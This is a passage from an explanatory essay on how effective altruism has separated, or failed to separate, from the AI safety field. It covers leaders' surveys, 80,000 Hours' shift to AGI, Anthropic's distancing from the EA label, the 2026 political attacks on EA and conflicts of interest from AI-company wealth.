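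In another essay that year, Reardon argued that people in AI safety might forget the field's purpose. Organisations play down their moral aims to win allies and hire talented people, planning to return to those aims once they have influence. He compared them to politicians who keep compromising until they no longer remember why they ran. He had met people who finished an introductory AI safety course apparently unaware that anyone worried about human extinction. A reader added that people seek status, which they earned inside EA by trying to reduce existential risk but earn in other ways in Washington or Silicon Valley. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes had seen a similar drawback when funders began to speak of "global catastrophic risks" instead of longtermism. He accepted that the new term might attract more resources, but thought it would lead people to neglect long-term work that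 was not about catastrophes and make the community's reasoning less clear.

Reardon did not think a crisis had arrived, and his evidence was a handful of conversations. His complaint also assumes that EA ranked the risks correctly. Someone who thinks discrimination by AI systems matters as much as extinction would consider the same course balanced.

### The argument from timelines

Which kind of movement is worth building depends partly on how soon transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In July 2023, MacAskill argued in reply to Koehler that if such AI arrives within about ten years, a movement devoted to AI safety looks better, because it sends people straight to the urgent problem. If it takes more than thirty years, he favoured a general EA movement, because the most important problem may change in that time, governments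 may take over much of the safety work, and a community with varied skills can adapt.

MacAskill thought the possibility of a longer wait for superintelligence deserved real weight. At the time, the best guess on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that superintelligence would arrive within a decade. But its users also saw about a 20 per cent chance that the step from "weakly general" AI to superintelligence would take over thirty years, so the chance of waiting more than thirty years in total was at least that high. MacAskill suggested that some people work only on AI for ten years and then reconsider, while others build EA.

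Part of his argument was that EA compounds because members recruit more members. As an invented example, suppose a given budget produces either ten AI safety workers or four EA members, and that the EA group then grows by 10 per cent a year while the AI safety group does not grow. The EA group catches up after about ten years and has about 70 members after thirty. But if the AI safety group also grows by 10 per cent a year, it stays two and a half times as large. The argument depends on EA growing faster than a movement with a single cause, and the applications at MIT suggested the reverse. MacAskill said he had tried to work out the sums and was not sure of the result.

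He also argues that an 18-year-old usually needs at least five years of training before contributing to AI safety, so if the critical period is the next ten years, half of it will have passed before the student can help. He sees this as a reason to favour EA groups on campus, whose members may end up working on something that matters later. One commenter replied that a student can organise a petition or a protest straight away.

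West doubted that adaptability matters more when there is more time. In his example, if only a year passed between the first sentient AI and the point when the values governing the future became fixed, EA could persuade people to drop everything and work on the problem. If a century passed, universities would set up departments for it and nobody would need EA. West and MacAskill can both be right, because a short wait leaves little time to recruit new members but makes flexible existing members more valuable. MacAskill later moved in this direction, writing in 2025 that with less time left, EA should worry more about its culture and less about growth, so that its members could change their minds quickly.

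### A wider task for EA

By October 2025, when MacAskill published that advice, much of the separation he had wanted in 2023 had happened. AI safety had its own institutions, and its groups were displacing EA ones on many campuses. He saw some people treating EA as a legacy movement that had done its job, and others wanting to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that EA instead help society through the whole transition to advanced AI by taking up problems that AI safety organisations mostly neglect, including the welfare and character of AI systems, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion and the governance of space. He suggested that these subjects make up at least 30 per cent of EA's teaching material and that about 15 per cent of its members initially work on them. Existing work on health, animals, AI safety and pandemics would continue.

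He also rejected the caution about EA's image that followed FTX. He thought years of talk about improving the brand had achieved little except to make EA's public discussion duller. EA would be controversial whatever it did, so its members might as well say what they believed. One commenter objected that he was judging EA by its supply of new ideas, when its charities and campaigns were doing well. Another thought EA's real weakness was that nobody could tell who was in charge or hold them to account, and that new causes would not fix this.

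Many of these disputes are about facts that nobody has established. Researchers could survey legislative staff to find out whether the EA name makes them less willing to work with AI safety advocates. They could also use a few years of career records to check whether AI safety groups produce as many lasting researchers as their application numbers suggest. Whether single-cause fields become less self-critical is also a factual question, though harder to measure. So is the date of transformative AI, but people have to decide whether to separate the movements before they know it.

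Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. People differ over how much candour they would give up for influence, and over whether AI has "gone well" if humanity survives but animals or sentient machines suffer. Koehler suspected that the crux was how confident a person is that AI matters more than every other problem. That confidence depends on an empirical estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and a value judgement about how much weight to give future generations and other species.

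## What did leaders and organisations do, and did distancing work?

In March 2023, four months after FTX failed, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a working group to discuss how much the movement should keep recruiting people under the EA name. Its eight members came mostly from Open Philanthropy, CEA and 80,000 Hours, and included MacAskill, Zabel and Bowerman. They met twice and then filled in an anonymous survey. The group had no decision-making power, but most of its members worked for the organisations that funded and ran much of EA's outreach.

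On average they rated the damage to the EA brand at 4.5, on a scale where 5 meant moderate and 10 meant catastrophic, and nobody rated it above 6. Even so, nearly all of them wanted more outreach focused on particular causes and proportionally less focused on EA. FTX was only one of their reasons, along with rapid progress in AI and the growing number of people outside EA who took its risks seriously. Zabel had argued for the same shift before FTX failed.

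All eight leaders opposed abandoning the term "effective altruism". Three liked the idea of renaming the EA Forum, perhaps to "MoreGood", and five did not. The leaders agreed that CEA should turn one of its three annual conferences into an event about existential risk or AI, mainly to learn from trying it. Six of the eight also thought that much EA outreach understated how much it was motivated by concern about existential risk, and that this was a problem. They thought the EA label could obscure an organisation's motives, although people often suspect organisations of hiding something when they drop the label.

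An organiser at EA NYC pointed out that nobody in the working group ran local events. She feared that funders would let experienced regional groups decline and then pay newcomers to rebuild the same skills under an AI safety name.

### What organisers and AI safety experts wanted

That August, CEA staff put similar questions to 45 people invited to the Meta Coordination Forum, a September 2023 meeting for leaders of EA community-building organisations. Forty-one replied, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

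| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid EA ideas and assumptions | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
| EA should focus more on building fields than on building EA | 4.7 |
| Some EA principles should be a core part of AI safety | 4.6 |
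| Events about single causes should replace all the main EA conferences | 3.1 |

The organisers wanted AI safety to rely less on EA, but they did not want EA to stop talking about AI. Their answers only weakly confirm the working group's views, because at least seven of the group's eight members were on the invitation list. One respondent warned against using AI safety to escape EA's past, and wanted EA to take responsibility for its history, including FTX.

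People who worked on AI safety were more willing to give up the name. Justen, Base and Li, all CEA staff, sent a survey to 54 experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 19 replied. A majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. But a majority thought that engaging with EA generally improved people's AI safety work, because it encouraged careful reasoning and sensible priorities. Only 14 people answered that question, and their average was 4.9, which is mildly favourable if the scale again ran from 1 to 7. Some respondents complained that EA seemed cultish or steered promising researchers into abstract, unproductive work.

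These majorities are compatible if contact with EA is helpful but its name does harm. Justen and colleagues warned, however, that CEA was less likely to know experts who thought EA made people's work worse. That bias probably inflated the praise for EA. It also makes the vote against the brand stronger evidence, since the vote came from people on good enough terms with CEA to answer its survey.

The experts were less sure how people outside EA who did important AI safety work viewed it. Their answers split evenly between favourably and unfavourably. EA may therefore still be a poor brand for an organisation that needs to work with everybody.

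Ordinary members had less say. Michel Justen summarised 36 responses to a survey that people had found through a single forum post. Seven respondents wanted AI safety and EA to remain distinct, and four wanted separate infrastructure, such as an AI safety counterpart to CEA. Five worried that a close association with EA would make people suspicious, for example in policy work. Respondents' support for building fields over building EA averaged 4.1, compared with 4.7 among organisers, but with samples this small the gap could be due to chance.

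### What organisations changed

Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy expected to spend proportionally more on building particular fields and less on building EA, though it still planned to support EA groups. It had started moving that way before the working group met. Its choices also influenced other organisations. In an anonymous survey, 23 of the forum's invitees rated how far their organisations deferred to the priorities of Open Philanthropy and CEA, and the averages were 4.4 and 2.1 out of 7, respectively.

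By 2025 a student could enter AI safety without passing through EA. MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety had a much stronger supply of people than the neglected problems he wanted EA to take up, because of MATS, a research training programme, and other fellowships. Some employers offered new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. Such pay would have attracted people from outside EA whatever EA's leaders had decided in 2023, so their plans only partly explain the field's independence.

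80,000 Hours made the most visible change. In March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the careers service would focus its proactive effort on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. Existing advice on other causes would stay online.

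In the essay about AI safety forgetting its purpose, Reardon took 80,000 Hours' new focus on AGI to mean that the organisation considered EA's analysis finished. Koehler, who runs its website, said Reardon had misread the change. Koehler said 80,000 Hours had always worked towards a stand-in for doing good, which had been career changes in general and was now careers that help AGI go well. Staff still compared problems as effective altruists do, but within AI. For example, Bowerman, by then chief executive, had recently spent several weeks considering whether misaligned systems, AI-assisted coups or the welfare of digital minds most needed more people. Koehler guessed that the new focus would bring somewhat fewer people into EA, but 80,000 Hours had no plans to stop linking to the EA Forum or advertising EA conferences.

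The change also made the organisation more open about its priorities. Five of the eight people in the 2023 working group had wanted it to be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk. Binksmith, a colleague of Koehler's, hoped that naming AGI would make the organisation's views on the most pressing problems clearer to readers.

### Anthropic's "outdated term"

Anthropic's staff were much less open about EA. When *Wired* asked about it for a 2025 article, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not "identify with that terminology" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

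EA Forum users responded by listing many ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, and a web page for their 2017 wedding said they were both excited about effective altruism. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has significant formal power over the company, and its three members at the time were the head of CEA, a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

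Several people defended the remarks:

- The pledges were more than ten years old, and EA had changed a great deal since. Someone can want to do good without belonging to its community.
- *Wired* had printed only a few dozen words from the two women, in an article that mentioned early investors' links to EA.
- An Anthropic employee who calls himself an effective altruist would not have said these things and found them misleading in isolation. But he thought almost anyone would look bad if a journalist searched their statements for the most damning ones.
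- Ben West thought that most people would consider it a low blow to quote a wedding website. He had seen candidates turn down leadership jobs in EA because they did not want forum users criticising their personal lives.

Most of the critics accepted that the Amodeis need not call themselves effective altruists. They objected that the remarks would mislead a reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic, and the defences do little to answer that objection. The remarks also did not keep the company out of stories about EA. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that neither Amodei had identified as an effective altruist, but mentioned the "deep EA ties" of Anthropic's early staff and funders in the same sentence.

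### The attacks of autumn 2026

Scribner was writing during a fight over regulation. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also gave loud warnings. President Trump called the danger a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher rules. He was already using that phrase in November 2025, when it appeared in the headline of *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

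Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explained why officials targeted EA. Many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies, often on safety, and the public associates them with predictions of human extinction. By attacking EA, opponents of regulation could try to discredit a much more widespread worry about AI before it led to legislation. It is not clear that this worked, since a recent *Politico* poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

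Partisan writers made other accusations. Strom's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (2026) used FTX against Anthropic. Calling him the financial godfather is a stretch, because FTX bought non-voting shares after other investors had got Anthropic started. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* pointed to $1.25 billion that six EA-aligned grantmakers had spent in 2025. Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) accused a network of campaign committees, charities and research groups of engineering public support for a slowdown. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel saw Coxon's resignation as part of such a campaign, although he thought Coxon's fears were sincere.

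The left also attacked EA. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in *The New Republic*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

Some critics took people's rejection of the effective altruist label as evidence that they were hiding their beliefs. Compact noted that many effective altruists had renounced the name after Bankman-Fried's downfall but said the ideas had endured. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, described Anthropic's newly rich employees as effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" or at least curious about EA. This description largely overlooks employees who have changed their minds about EA.

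EA's own organisations chose to talk more. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because people were now curious about the movement. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that AI safety got the most emphasis in EA but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health and development had received much more money for years. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that EA had no leader or spokesperson, though it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complained that much of the movement was staying silent and wrote that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

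Defenders of AI safety mostly answered the charge about money. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks for their own purposes. He conceded that many well-funded groups were also trying to publicise AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Adelstein, a defender of EA, had told Fortune (2025) that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

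This evidence doesn't show that distancing failed, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. If AI safety groups had kept the EA name and recruited only through EA clubs, the White House might have had many more targets. News stories are also a skewed sample, because journalists write about the ties they can find. A think tank that dropped the EA name in 2023 and has had useful meetings with legislators since would not appear in them. The officials' main complaint was that AI safety would slow American companies down and let China get ahead. They would have had that complaint even if FTX had never existed, so their attacks are weak evidence of whether distancing limited the damage from the fraud.

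Public concern about AI is also weak evidence that distancing worked, because AI became far more capable over the same years. A fairer test would compare organisations that dropped the EA name with similar ones that kept it.

### Too close to the AI companies

By November 2026 some people who wanted to stop dangerous AI had a different reason to keep away from EA. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published on the same site, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks similarly warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Trump's officials accused EA of holding the industry back, but Williams thought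 it was too close to the industry to do that.

Williams's article came out on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile article, estimated that the shares people at the leading AI companies had promised to philanthropy would be worth well over $100 billion if the companies went public above their latest valuations. Some of this money may go to organisations that evaluate Anthropic or propose rules for it.

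Staff also move between EA organisations and AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving EA's largest AI safety funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

A commenter had raised the conflict of interest during the argument over the *Wired* article. If people in EA expect Anthropic's staff to fund their work, they may criticise Anthropic less, criticise OpenAI more or favour policies that suit Anthropic, perhaps without noticing. A policymaker who knew about the money would reasonably want proof that it had not influenced the advice these people gave, and such proof is hard to give in a technical field that changes quickly. The commenter suggested a firewall between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the people who choose which projects to fund, but thought it would help only somewhat.

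The Anthropic employee who had defended his colleagues pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with EA. That counts against the idea that the movement simply does what Anthropic wants, though it does not show who will get the new money. Dropping the EA name would not remove the conflict, because an AI safety group with no connection to EA would have the same problem if Anthropic's shareholders paid its salaries. An EA-branded group could avoid much of the conflict by turning down the shareholders' money.
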